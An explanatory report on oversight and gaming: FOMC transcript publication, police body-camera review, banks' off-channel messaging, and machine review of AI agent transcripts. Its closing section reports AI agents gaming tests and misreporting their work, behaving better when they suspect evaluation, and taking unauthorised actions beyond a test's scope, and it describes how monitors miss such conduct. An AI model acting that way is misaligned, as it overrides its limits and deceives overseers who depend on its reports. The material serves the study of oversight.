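Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared what members said with how they voted between 1989 and 1997. Voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's interest-rate proposal 11.8% of the time and non-voters 19.3%, while only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. The original article put the two rates of spoken disagreement at 28% and 34%, and Meade corrected them after two other economists pointed out the error. Hand coding can evidently go badly wrong too, which matters when it is the standard for judging a machine.

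Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, asked whether publication made members more reluctant to object aloud. They studied the same years and found that members voiced less dissent from the chairman's proposals after 1993. Their working paper, Meade and Stasavage (2004), reports the decline for opinions on both the current interest rate and the "bias", a signal about future policy. But they compared averages before and after the change, and members may have had less to argue about during the steady growth of the mid-1990s.

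*Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) uses a longer series, in which a language model trained on the votes scores the disagreement in the transcripts from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.43 before the change to 0.24 after it. However, scores had been falling since the early 1980s, so publication cannot explain the whole difference.

They also test whether the remaining disagreement became less informative. Before 1993, disagreement had no detectable relation to later economic growth. Afterwards the relation was positive, most clearly for disagreement recorded in the minutes. This is the opposite of what one would expect if publication had silenced the best-informed dissenters. However, the earlier estimates are too imprecise to establish that the relation changed, and no index can measure objections that members kept to themselves.

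### A later challenge

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) extends the analysis to 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. It counts a disagreement when a member recommends an interest rate at least a quarter of a point away from the chair's. After 1993, disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points among governors and about 4 among regional presidents. The larger fall among governors seems to conflict with the findings of Hansen and colleagues, whose main results became stronger when they left out the governors. But Hansen and colleagues compare members by experience, while this paper compares them by office, so both could be right.

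Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical governor cares more about reputation than the typical president. But they use the change in behaviour after 1993 to separate concern for reputation from policy preferences, so this estimate is not independent evidence. Another possibility is that governors moved their arguments elsewhere. They work in the same building as the chairman, and the former governor Laurence Meyer recalled that Greenspan visited each of them the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

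Calomiris (2020) argues that members settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Governors cast 208 of the committee's 449 official dissents between 1957 and 2013, but only 4 of the 76 after 1993. Hansen and colleagues reply that the committee largely follows federal open-government rules, which discourage a secret meeting of all the members, but they accept that members talked privately. If members moved their arguments to those private conversations, the transcripts make publication appear to have suppressed more dissent than it did.

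Less dissent would also do little harm if the lost objections were poor ones. Iaryczower and colleagues test this with a model in which each member recommends tighter or looser policy and the economy is in either a boom or a recession. They estimate that publication made recommendations more accurate in recessions and less accurate in booms, with a net improvement if both kinds of error count equally. They attribute this mainly to members suppressing their personal leanings towards high or low rates to look competent and unbiased. By this account, much of what disappeared was bias, so the effect is closer to deterrence than to chilling. The conclusion depends on reducing each decision to two options and inferring which was right largely from the pattern of recommendations.

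Publication also seems to have changed whose approval members sought. When members expected publication, regional presidents whose districts had unusually high unemployment recommended lower rates. The researchers did not find this pattern in the earlier period. These presidents might have been giving the committee useful information or trying to impress people back home. In the model, larger differences between regions led to more policy errors once members expected publication.

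### When police make fewer stops

The Fed case has two advantages that studies of police withdrawal usually lack. Members did not expect the change, and it was not a response to worsening discussions in the committee. Scrutiny of a police department often follows a scandal or a death. Protests, resignations, new rules and a public less willing to call the police may come at the same time, and any of them could reduce the number of stops.

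Reported police stops in New York have fallen by more than 95% since 2011, and the court's oversight was meant to bring about a large fall. Some of the fall could be due to officers leaving more stops unreported. But even if officers reported every stop in 2011 and now fail to report 41% of them, as in the monitor's 2024 audits, the true number has still fallen by more than 90%.

The kind of stop officers give up matters more than the number. If officers in New York give up 100 random stops that they would have started themselves, the retired judges' findings imply that about 46 would have been unconstitutional. If the 100 stops are responses to calls, only about 11 would have been unconstitutional, and someone who asked for help may not have received it. A department worried about withdrawal should therefore look first at how quickly and how often its officers respond to calls, which it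 can measure from dispatch records without relying on the officers' own reports.

A lawful stop may also achieve nothing. Suppose officers find 20 illegal weapons in 1,000 stops before review begins, and 18 in 500 stops afterward. They have halved their stops but found only a tenth fewer weapons, so most of the stops they gave up were unproductive. If they had found only 10 weapons in the 500 stops, they would have cut productive and unproductive stops alike. Analysts would need to know that the number of people carrying weapons had not changed, which is hard to show in a year of protests or rising crime.

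The comparison between newcomers and veterans at the Fed could also be used here. If officers withdraw because they fear for their careers, those awaiting promotion should cut back more than colleagues close to retirement in the same precinct and month. Falling crime or a new citywide rule would affect both groups. A department could make the test more convincing by introducing machine review in some precincts before others, in random order.

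### What people say and what they do

Greenspan opposed publication, and his testimony was a forecast of how members would behave. It was partly right, since members asked fewer questions, but he did not mention that they might also prepare better. Surveys of employees, patients or callers have the same weakness if they collect only forecasts. The question "Would you speak less openly if software analysed this call?" also reveals the suspected cause and encourages people to agree. Researchers can instead ask about past behaviour, for example "In the past month, did you decide against raising a concern with your manager?", and ask why in a later question. Even then, people may forget, or may blame the software when they stayed silent for another reason.

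Observed behaviour is better evidence than stated attitudes, but a recording can't show what somebody left out. In a hypothetical test at a clinic, staff would record every consultation with consent and tell a randomly chosen half of the patients that software will also analyse the conversation. Everyone would then fill in a confidential questionnaire about drinking, drug use and missed medication. Suppose 30% of both groups report heavy drinking on the questionnaire, but only 18% of the patients told about the software mention it to the doctor, compared with 24% of the others. The announcement would then have stopped 6 in every 100 patients from telling the doctor, an effect that a survey about attitudes to recording could not measure.

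In Phoenix, most of the officers whom researchers first asked to wear a camera refused. Their refusal is better evidence of their attitudes than an opinion poll, though it doesn't show whether they feared unfair discipline, disliked the equipment or had something to hide. People who strongly dislike being analysed are likely to stay out of voluntary trials, so such trials will tend to understate chilling in a workplace where nobody can opt out.

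### Who should see the record, and when

The Bank of England responded to the conflict between preparation and candour by splitting its meetings. Its Monetary Policy Committee debates freely on the first day and mostly reads prepared statements on the second. In 2015, following a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, the Bank committed to publish transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. Hansen and colleagues favour this arrangement because members still have to justify their positions, while half-formed ideas stay private. In *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, Hays interviews Ellen Meade, who expects Warsh to seek more open debate at the Fed as well.

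Police unions could make a version of Greenspan's argument, that officers who fear a reviewer will stop using their judgement. The evidence on machine scores gives them good grounds to ask that no officer be disciplined on a score alone, and that officers be able to see and contest the clips behind it. It gives them much weaker grounds to keep the footage from outside reviewers, because an officer who stops someone is using state power over that person, unlike someone making a tentative remark in a policy debate.

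Civil liberties advocates are torn between opening footage to outside reviewers, as in the "civic data" proposal described earlier, and protecting privacy. The footage shows drivers, victims and bystanders, often in distress, and most of them never agreed to be in a searchable archive. Giving outside reviewers access under strict confidentiality, and publishing only totals, would protect these people better than releasing recordings. Analysing only the officer's speech would protect them more, but would omit the other person's replies.

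Supporters of machine review, including the Stanford team in New York, propose leaving decisions to human reviewers as the main safeguard. That protects officers from some of the software's errors, but it doesn't limit what else a department might search for once it has transcribed everything. A written list of permitted searches, with a log that an outside auditor can inspect, would address this more directly.

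A delay like the Fed's would suit some of these uses better than others. A court checking whether a department complies with an order can wait several months for its sample, and by then the outcomes of many of the incidents will be known. A supervisor who wants to correct an officer's habits needs the footage within days.

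## Case records: how overseen parties avoid or game the record

An officer who is wary of review can make fewer stops, or make the same stops and keep them out of the record. Gaming means improving a score, or staying out of the record, without improving the conduct the score is meant to measure. An officer might leave the camera off, give the video a misleading label, or say things mainly because software will analyze them. Later, the department might withhold the footage or cancel the contract for reviewing it.

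Most of the evidence comes from regulators' orders, audits and news investigations. These case records often describe in detail how particular people avoided review, but they can't show how common avoidance is, because people who avoid review successfully don't appear in them.

### Cameras left off

Katz and Huff (2022), in *The Achilles heel of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, studied more than 146,000 incidents in Phoenix between May 2017 and November 2018, all involving officers with department-assigned cameras. They started from police incident records rather than videos, so they could count incidents that had no recording. A summary of the study, *Departmental policies key to police officers' decisions to activate body-worn cameras* (2022), reports the activation rates.

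| Phoenix incidents | Share with the camera on |
|---|---|
| Violent and property incidents | about 75% |
| Stops and other calls | 60% |
| Male officers | about 70% |
| Female officers | 59% |
| Rule: turn the camera on at contact | 40% |
| Rule: turn the camera on when sent to a call | 73% |

The department announced the stricter rule in August 2017, and it took effect in February 2018. According to the summary, activation rose by 315% after the announcement and 295% after the rule took effect. These must be increases in the odds, since a rate of 40% cannot quadruple, whereas going from 40% to 73% multiplies the odds by about four. Because the two increases are similar, the rise seems to have come with the announcement, perhaps because officers learned from it that their commanders were paying attention. Katz and Huff caution that their findings are not causal.

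Police Chief Magazine's *Variations of Body-Worn Camera Activations* lists three possible reasons for a missing recording: the officer forgot, chose not to record, or had no time. Lack of time fits the Phoenix figures poorly, since violent incidents presumably leave the least time. Forgetting fits better, since a dispatcher's call can act as a reminder, but an officer who wanted some stops to go unrecorded would produce the same pattern. If an officer's unrecorded stops led to more complaints than the same officer's recorded ones, that would suggest the officer chose not to record them, although the difference could also arise because cameras discourage complaints.

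Even under the stricter rule, more than a quarter of incidents had no recording, which leaves the true rate of violations very uncertain. If reviewers found a violation in 5% of the recorded incidents, the rate across all incidents could be anywhere from 3.7% to 30.7% under the stricter rule, and from 2% to 62% under the earlier one.

A camera can also be on but capture too little. The City of Aurora's *Body-Worn Camera Compliance Audit Part 1* (2022) found that the Colorado city's police mostly followed the rules on uploading and categorising videos but needed to improve on activation, muting and the use of buffer mode, in which the camera keeps only the last few moments until the officer starts a recording. A muted video still counts as a recording, but software that analyses only speech cannot score it.

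### Business on private phones

US rules require banks to keep their staff's written messages about securities and derivatives business. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for failing to do so. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), employees, including managing directors and other senior supervisors, had for years discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and nobody hid it within the firm. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, learned of the practice from a third party's messages. It had already subpoenaed some of the unrecorded messages.

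People who make no effort to hide a practice from their bosses are probably doing it for convenience. One trading desk at Bank of America seems to have acted more deliberately. According to the CFTC's 2022 settlement order, *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.*, traders on the desk had a group chat by ordinary text message from about 2015. Around the end of 2020, the head of the desk told several of them to move to WhatsApp and regularly reminded them to delete messages. In March 2021, when the bank knew that the CFTC was investigating the desk's trading, he started a group on Signal, an encrypted app, and had a trader set its messages to disappear after a day. He also asked two outside brokers to use Signal. The bank admitted the wider failure to keep records but neither admitted nor denied the findings about deletion.

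In May 2021 the CFTC told the bank it wanted to talk to him about these messages. He turned off automatic deletion and began telling traders to use approved channels, but the group sent about 250 more messages on Signal before closing the chat in August. He continued to run the desk until he resigned in 2022.

The bank monitored its approved channels, and from 2020 it issued phones that could archive texts. Software that scanned every message on those channels would still have missed these conversations. They were discovered because any participant in a conversation can keep a copy. The bank later examined the personal devices of 30 employees and found that the vast majority had broken its policy. If it picked people it already suspected, that share is a poor estimate for the rest of the staff.

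The CFTC (2022) settled similar charges with affiliates of 11 financial institutions on a single day. In *Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero Regarding Holding Wall Street Accountable*, one of its commissioners called the practice evasive and said it undermined law enforcement. The SEC's present leadership is less concerned. It said in a statement, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), that the previous leadership brought 95 such cases, with $2.3 billion in penalties, and identified no direct harm to investors.

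An investigator looking for harm would have needed the unrecorded messages, and JPMorgan acknowledged that its failures had deprived the SEC of evidence, in some instances permanently. The lack of identified harm is therefore weak evidence that there was none, although much of the chat may well have been harmless.

### Labels and trimmed videos

Officers in New York labelled some stops as lesser encounters and left the stops undocumented. This is the best-measured example of misleading labels, although the audits can't show how many officers mislabelled stops on purpose. A department can also limit what reviewers see by deciding where an incident begins and ends.

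After Aurora police killed Kilyn Lewis in May 2024, a television station sued for the unedited footage. According to *KUSA v. Miller Judgment* (2025), the city admitted that it had "clipped" five officers' videos. It argued that state law required it to disclose only footage of the "incident" of alleged misconduct, and that it had done so. That reading of the law matters for machine review because software given only a clip can't score what officers say on the way to a scene or to each other afterwards, and those remarks can reveal what they intended.

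### Courtesy aimed at the software

Detailed cases of people gaming an automated courtesy score are scarce. The best evidence is that some officers in the trials described earlier admitted they were deliberately following Truleo's scoring rules.

Documented cases of this kind of gaming are scarce partly because it is hard to notice. A deleted chat leaves a gap, and someone else may have a copy, but when an officer pads an explanation to a driver, the video looks ordinary and gets a high score. The driver has little reason to complain, and the officer, the department and the vendor all look better when scores rise. Outsiders seldom see the scores. Undark's *Police Turn to AI to Review Bodycam Footage* reports that the vast majority of departments using Truleo won't publish what it finds. Truleo's co-founder, Anthony Tassone, attributes this to pressure from police unions and management.

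Tassone also told NPR that Truleo works best when officers can see how it assesses them, and he compared them to athletes watching last night's game. Officers need to see their results to learn from them, but the results also show them which behavior scores well.

Gaming can leave a statistical trace when a score has a sharp threshold. Truleo rewarded explanations of more than 25 words. Suppose that before officers saw their scores, 10% of explanations had 21 to 25 words and 9% had 26 to 30, and that afterwards the shares were 3% and 18%. If officers were simply explaining more, short and long explanations alike would get longer, but here the change is concentrated around the threshold. A department could run this check on transcripts it already has. People would still need to read the longer explanations to find out whether they told drivers anything useful.

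The number of known cases is almost no guide to the total. Ten known cases imply about 20 in all if outsiders expose half of all gaming, but about 500 if they expose one case in fifty. Estimating the total requires an independent list of events to sample from, as Katz and Huff had in Phoenix. Their list shows how often recordings were missing, but not how often officers intended that.

### Footage that departments withhold

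ProPublica examined all 101 known killings by American police in June 2022 and confirmed that body-camera video existed for 79 of them. More than a year later, authorities or families had released footage of 33. ProPublica requested footage of the other 46. In 26 cases the agencies refused or did not reply, and in 14 they asked for fees ranging from $19 to nearly $16,000. Six departments eventually handed over the footage for free.

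State law often supports departments that withhold footage. North Carolina requires a court order for public release, and Alabama, Kansas and South Carolina make footage confidential by default. Eleven of the departments told ProPublica that they couldn't release video during an investigation, which may be a reasonable precaution for a few months. New York's police department has a policy of releasing video of critical incidents within 30 days, but it had released video of only 64 of 380 incidents, and met the deadline for only two. It cited privacy, local laws and department policies.

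Releasing only some footage can mislead more than releasing none. In 2017 New York police killed Miguel Richards in his bedroom, the first killing by the city's officers that a body camera recorded. *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras* (Umansky and Farooq, 2023) recounts that the department published a compilation from four officers' cameras and described it as showing "the event as a totality". Richards's father later learned that the department had not released all the footage.

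The Marshall Project (2023), summarising the same investigation, reports that departments have kept footage from the agencies responsible for investigating police misconduct, as well as from the public. This matters because an independent body that can see the video can provide oversight even when the public can't see it. Withholding also affects research, since EgoPolice, the test of visible events described earlier, used public videos, and its accuracy figures may not apply to footage that departments withhold.

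### Seattle and Aurora stop using Truleo

Seattle's police department began using Truleo in 2021. The department renewed the contract for two years on January 15, 2023, and cancelled it on February 7, according to Carter's *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny*.

On January 23, a body camera recorded Daniel Auderer, vice-president of the police union, laughing about a woman whom a police car had killed that day. He was on the phone with the union's president, Mike Solan. News reports on January 30 and February 3 revealed that the department was using Truleo. KUOW's *Seattle police ended body camera analysis*, a story by the newsroom Open Vallejo, reports that Solan confronted the police chief and that, by Solan's account, the department ended its Truleo contract the same day.

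Solan gave his reasons in *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (Axios, 2023). He said the department had been analysing officers' footage without telling them, a change in working conditions that it should have negotiated with the union. Like the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington, he was also concerned about the privacy of people on the recordings. Tassone replied that the software separates officers' speech from civilians' and focuses on the officers. The department blamed labour concerns, reactions to the news coverage and a lack of interest from the city council.

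Joel Merkel, who co-chaired one of the city's police oversight bodies, called the timing suspicious. Truleo marked videos as a risk if they contained certain words, such as "dead", so it might have flagged the call. Even the ACLU of Washington found the cancellation troubling.

However, the news reports are enough to explain when the union objected. The contract remained in place for two weeks after the call, and there is no public evidence that the software flagged the call. It is unclear whether Auderer knew he was being recorded. He later told investigators that he hadn't known, but at the end of the footage he seems to notice the camera and switch it off. He said he had been mocking the way lawyers argue over compensation.

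The case shows that a union complaint to the chief could end the review of every officer's footage, and that the department had made this easier by starting the review in secret. It doesn't establish that anyone cancelled the software to hide the call, because a department employee eventually found the recording during routine work and a department lawyer referred it to investigators in August. Solan has since told NPR that he doesn't oppose Truleo itself but wants to negotiate how the department uses it. Vallejo, California, had also cancelled the software after its police union campaigned against it.

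Aurora is a weaker example of avoidance. City attorneys had told the council that Truleo would help the department comply with its consent decree sooner. Denver7's *ACLU Colorado opposes AI review of Aurora PD body camera video* reported objections about privacy and surveillance. CBS News' *Aurora Police Department getting new AI system to review bodycam footage* reported that Art Acevedo, the interim chief who backed the purchase, had previously worked for Truleo. He said the city saw no conflict of interest because the discussions had begun before he arrived.

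The City of Aurora's *Chief Acevedo to Depart Aurora Police Department* (2024) gives his last day as January 22, 2024. The city let its one-year contract for the software lapse that March, months before The Denver Post reported the trial's favourable results. The city's reason is unclear. The loss of Acevedo, the software's main supporter, or the $250,000 price could explain the decision just as well as resistance to scrutiny could.

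Philadelphia kept spot checks of footage but bars supervisors from disciplining officers for what the checks reveal. Hans Menos, former head of the city's civilian oversight body, told ProPublica that the police union had pushed for this rule and that it was worse than not requiring any review of footage. Incentive theory gives the rule some support, since officers have less reason to game a check that can't lead to discipline. But a supervisor who finds serious misconduct during a spot check needs to be able to act on it.

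### Remedies and the evidence for them

Some cameras start automatically when an officer switches on the patrol car's emergency lights or draws a weapon, so recording in those situations doesn't depend on the officer's memory or choice. The Phoenix results support automatic activation only indirectly, since officers there still had to press the button. A trigger tied to a car's lights also doesn't cover stops on foot. People can also avoid automatic recording by switching channels, as Bank of America's traders did when they kept using their own phones despite already having ones that archived their texts. An officer in the street can't switch channels so easily, but muting the camera has much the same effect.

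Matching recordings against dispatch logs shows which videos are missing. Aurora's auditors recommended that the police set a normal ratio of videos to calls and investigate departures from it, and the department agreed. A ratio alone can hide the worst gaps, where a call has no video at all. If two officers attend each of 100 calls, there should be 200 videos. A total of 150 could mean that 50 calls have one video instead of two, or that 25 calls have none, and checking each call shows which. Katz and Huff showed that researchers can compare incidents with camera records on a large scale, but they did not test whether officers record more when they know that someone is comparing them. The method also misses any stop that an officer starts and never reports.

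Random human checks catch padded courtesy, because a person can notice when a 27-word explanation has no content. They find missing recordings only if reviewers draw the sample from a list of incidents. The weekly video checks in Phoenix could show that an officer had started recording late, but they could not detect an officer's failure to record at all.

The case for changing criteria without notice rests almost entirely on theory. The trials in Aurora and Richland County varied who received the feedback but did not change the scoring rules. A department could try a simple version by replacing the word count, without notice, with a check on whether the officer named the offence. Officers who had been padding would lose points, while those who had been explaining properly would mostly keep them. The dispute in Seattle is a reason to tell officers that they are being reviewed and on which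 qualities, and to keep only the exact indicators secret.

Financial regulators have used large fines more than any other remedy. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the SEC's cases made firms take record-keeping more seriously. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that the SEC has refused to soften earlier settlements to match the better terms that later firms obtained. We can't tell from the number of cases whether traders now use private apps less, because that number depends on how hard regulators look. The incentives are also poorly aimed, since the bank pays the fine for apps that traders use for their own convenience.

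Having an outside custodian hold the archive would protect it from deletion and make it harder for a department to end review by cancelling a contract. *In the Matter of J. P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2023), in NYU's Securities Enforcement Empirical Database, records that JPMorgan deleted about 47 million electronic communications from early 2018. A second copy held elsewhere would have preserved them, whether the deletion was deliberate or a mistake. None of these cases tested outside custody of police footage, and moving control outside the department does not guarantee access. In North Carolina, where judges decide what the public may see, even a victim's family must petition a court for a copy of the video. An outside custodian would therefore need a legal duty to give oversight bodies the footage by a deadline those bodies could enforce.

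## Machine review of AI agents' transcripts

When a developer asks an AI agent to repair software, the agent may work for hours, reading files and running commands while nobody watches. It leaves an agent transcript, a log of its messages, its tool calls (commands, searches and other actions) and, if the developer keeps it, its written reasoning. AI companies accumulate hundreds of millions of these logs. Like police departments with their video, they have too much for people to review, so they use AI.

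Scalable oversight means checking AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. With police footage, the main problem is volume. A retired judge who watches a recording of a stop can usually tell whether it was lawful, so software only has to choose which stops the judge should watch. An agent's work can also be difficult to check. If the agent deletes a failing test and reports that it has fixed the program, anyone who reads the log can see the problem. But if it writes a repair that works only on the examples in the test, an expert may need an afternoon to notice. Oversight of agents therefore often relies on a machine to judge the work.

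Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, interviewed 25 experts about this work. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, distinguishes between auditing a model before release, monitoring it in operation, and investigating after an incident. Transcripts are useful for all three. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

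### Summarising, searching and scoring

A reviewer who doesn't yet know what to look for can have a model summarise every transcript and then group similar summaries. A thousand software repairs might fall into a large group where the agent fixed the fault, a smaller one where it gave up, and a handful where it changed the tests. Anthropic's Clio, from 2024, was an early system of this kind. The method is good for finding out what agents usually do but worse at finding rare misconduct, which can disappear into a larger group, especially if the summary repeats the agent's claim that it fixed the fault.

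A model can search transcripts for behaviour that the reviewer can describe. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, uses a language model to help people explore and ask questions about large sets of transcripts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used it to examine agents' runs on four benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The team started with simple questions, such as whether the agent had followed instructions or gamed the benchmark, and then refined each one, usually into a full decision tree in plain language, which GPT-5 applied to the transcripts. For the software repair, the question "Did the agent cheat?" would flag many innocent edits. It would be better to ask whether the agent changed a test, whether the user had asked for that, and whether the change made a failing test pass.

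The team also compared how often agents succeeded in runs with and without a given flag. These comparisons need the same care as the parole studies. If agents double-check their work mainly when a task is hard, double-checking will correlate with failure even if it helps.

Newer tools structure the review of longer runs. Inspect Scout stores transcripts and runs automated scanners over them. *Transect* (2026) builds on it by placing the scanners' results on a timeline of the agent's turns, and lets a reviewer go from there to the original passage. Its developers acknowledge that it can't make up for too few runs.

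A second model can also score each transcript, or each action while the agent is still working. Software that does this is called a monitor. It may read the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and some monitors can block an action before it takes effect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent monitorable to the extent that it can be caught when it does something undesirable.

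Some researchers doubt that reading transcripts is necessary, since a properly designed test should already show whether an agent works. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) replies that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in practice, which one success or failure can't do. That seems right, since an agent could get full marks by deleting the failing test. The paper also considers the objection that large-scale log analysis has the same limitations as the tests it examines, and answers that an imperfect signal is still worth its modest cost. That answer is good enough for a researcher improving a benchmark, but a company that relies on log analysis to catch serious misconduct needs to know how often it fails.

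### How often reviewer models agree with people

Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement two reviewers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *iPrefBench* (2026) calculated kappa for agents that operate a mobile phone for a user, and *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) did so for agents with a series of subgoals to complete. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared a reviewer model with doctoral students who specialise in AI safety.

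| Study | What the reviewer model judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *iPrefBench* | Whether the agent met specific criteria | 0.89 |
| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* | Whether the agent reached each subgoal | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| *Your Agent May Misevolve* | Safety when agents create and reuse tools | 0.72 and 0.82 |

These figures are high, and much better than TrustStat's correlations with human coders, but some of them overstate the machine's performance. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* counted ambiguous cases as agreement. If 10 cases in 100 were ambiguous and the model was wrong on half of those, this rule would add five percentage points. The two figures for tool use rest on only 25 cases each. In *iPrefBench*, one person labelled each transcript, so the study can't show how often a second person would have agreed.

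Human reviewers also disagree about agents, even on the seemingly simple question of whether an agent completed a task on a phone. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four graduate students judged whether each run had succeeded. Pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled the rest by discussion.

Reviewer models also do better on some questions than on others. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 200 cases involving software agents. The models agreed strongly with them about concrete violations, such as an agent using up computing resources, but struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions overall. Software in the police studies similarly recognised handcuffing more reliably than respect, though the reasons partly differ. People disagree about what respect is, whereas judging whether an agent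 followed its instructions is hard because the reviewer has to keep track of everything the agent did across a long log.

High agreement can also come from a lopsided sample. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and had two models judge whether agents took them. On one kind of task the judges agreed on 86.4% of runs, but kappa was only 0.52. These figures imply chance agreement of about 72%, which is what two reviewers would reach if each independently gave the more common verdict on a random 83% of runs. The judges had different thresholds for what counted as noise.

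The share of a reviewer's flags that are correct depends on how common misconduct is, as it does with police footage, so none of these figures shows what that share would be when misconduct is rare.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search that year for extremely rare cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions had described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

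The company began with about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and had an AI agent search them. The search found three incidents, which the company disclosed in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

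Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed all of those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

If each incident is counted as one transcript, the base rate is about one in 120 million. Police proposals usually have a person check every flag as a safeguard, but this is impossible at this scale. One person working 1,800 hours a year would need 85 years to read the 9.2 million transcripts at a minute each. Anthropic had to use a model for the second stage as well as the first search.

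Auditors reading transcripts at random would have to read more than half the archive to have a 95% chance of including even one of these four incidents. A clean random sample would also give little reassurance about events this rare. If auditors read 3,000 random transcripts and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, or 481,000 bad transcripts. Random audits are still the right way to measure common faults, such as agents overstating what they have done. The case for targeted searching is stronger for rare and serious faults than it is in policing.

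That makes recall more important, but finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that recall is high. A search that catches only half of such incidents would catch all four about once in 16 tries. The four also came from tests built by the same partner and had the same cause, so a search that found one was likely to find the others.

Developers can get better evidence than police can about how well automated review works, because they can run agents in simulated incidents and count how many the reviewer detects. Police should not stage unlawful searches to test their software. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on the automated monitoring of agents working inside the company, including evaluations of that monitoring. However, simulated incidents may not resemble the ones nobody has thought of.

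### Labels that mislead, and faults in common

Human labels are not always a reliable standard. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt agents to cheat. The automatic grader marked some runs as cheating. When peralice skimmed them, the model's account of its work sounded honest, so peralice thought the grader had bugs. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what the solution was doing. If those first impressions had been used as labels in a validation study, correct flags would have counted as false alarms.

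This case had a right answer, unlike the disputes over police footage, where people disagreed about the law or about respect. The agent's plausible description led the human away from that answer. Annotators who label agent transcripts should check the agent's claims against its actions, as an auditor would compare a stop report with the video.

Using two reviewer models helps only if they make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of violations, both will miss 4% when their errors are independent, but 20% when they miss the same ones. *BAITBENCH* offers a small piece of evidence on this. Its two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, agreed on 93.6% of all runs. The researchers also collected human labels, mostly for cases they chose because they were difficult. In 23 cases where both models gave the same clear verdict and the human was also sure, the human disagreed with them five times.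 Because the cases were hard, the models' general accuracy is probably much better than 18 in 23. The disagreements still suggest that models from different companies can make the same mistakes, though the study can't rule out that the humans were wrong instead.

A reviewer may also share the faults of the agent it reviews. Claude, for example, reviewed the transcripts of its own incidents. If an agent breaks a rule because it misreads the instructions, another copy of the same model may misread them the same way and miss the violation. Human institutions have a similar problem. New York police supervisors accepted many stops that the retired judges did not. But supervisors differ from one another, and a department can bring in a judge. When the work is too hard for people to check, the only outside reviewer available to a developer may be another model.

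### When an agent suspects a test

Before releasing a model, developers and evaluators give it test tasks and review what it does. These reviews are informative only if the model behaves in much the same way on real tasks. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

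The 96% is not evidence of deceit, since the suspicion was correct. It also doesn't show that the model can tell a test from real work. To judge how worrying the figure is, evaluators need to know how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If it did so in 96% of real tasks, the suspicion would not help it tell them from tests. If it did so in 5% of them, it could separate the two almost perfectly, and good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

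Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, but it measures something narrower. In its audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does little to estimate the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. Without such estimates, readers can't tell how far to discount the test results.

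Testers can measure the effect by running an agent again with one line changed. peralice took a task with a tempting shortcut and added a sentence telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from one task, chosen because it had been revealing before, and peralice calls them very tentative. Still, this randomised trial took days, whereas the police trials of Truleo took months, and no trial could put the same officer through the same stop twice.

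Repeated runs also help after something has gone wrong, because they give a much better estimate of how often it happens than a single run could. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test that AISI ran with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs, so the true rate for that setting could be between about 11% and 35%.

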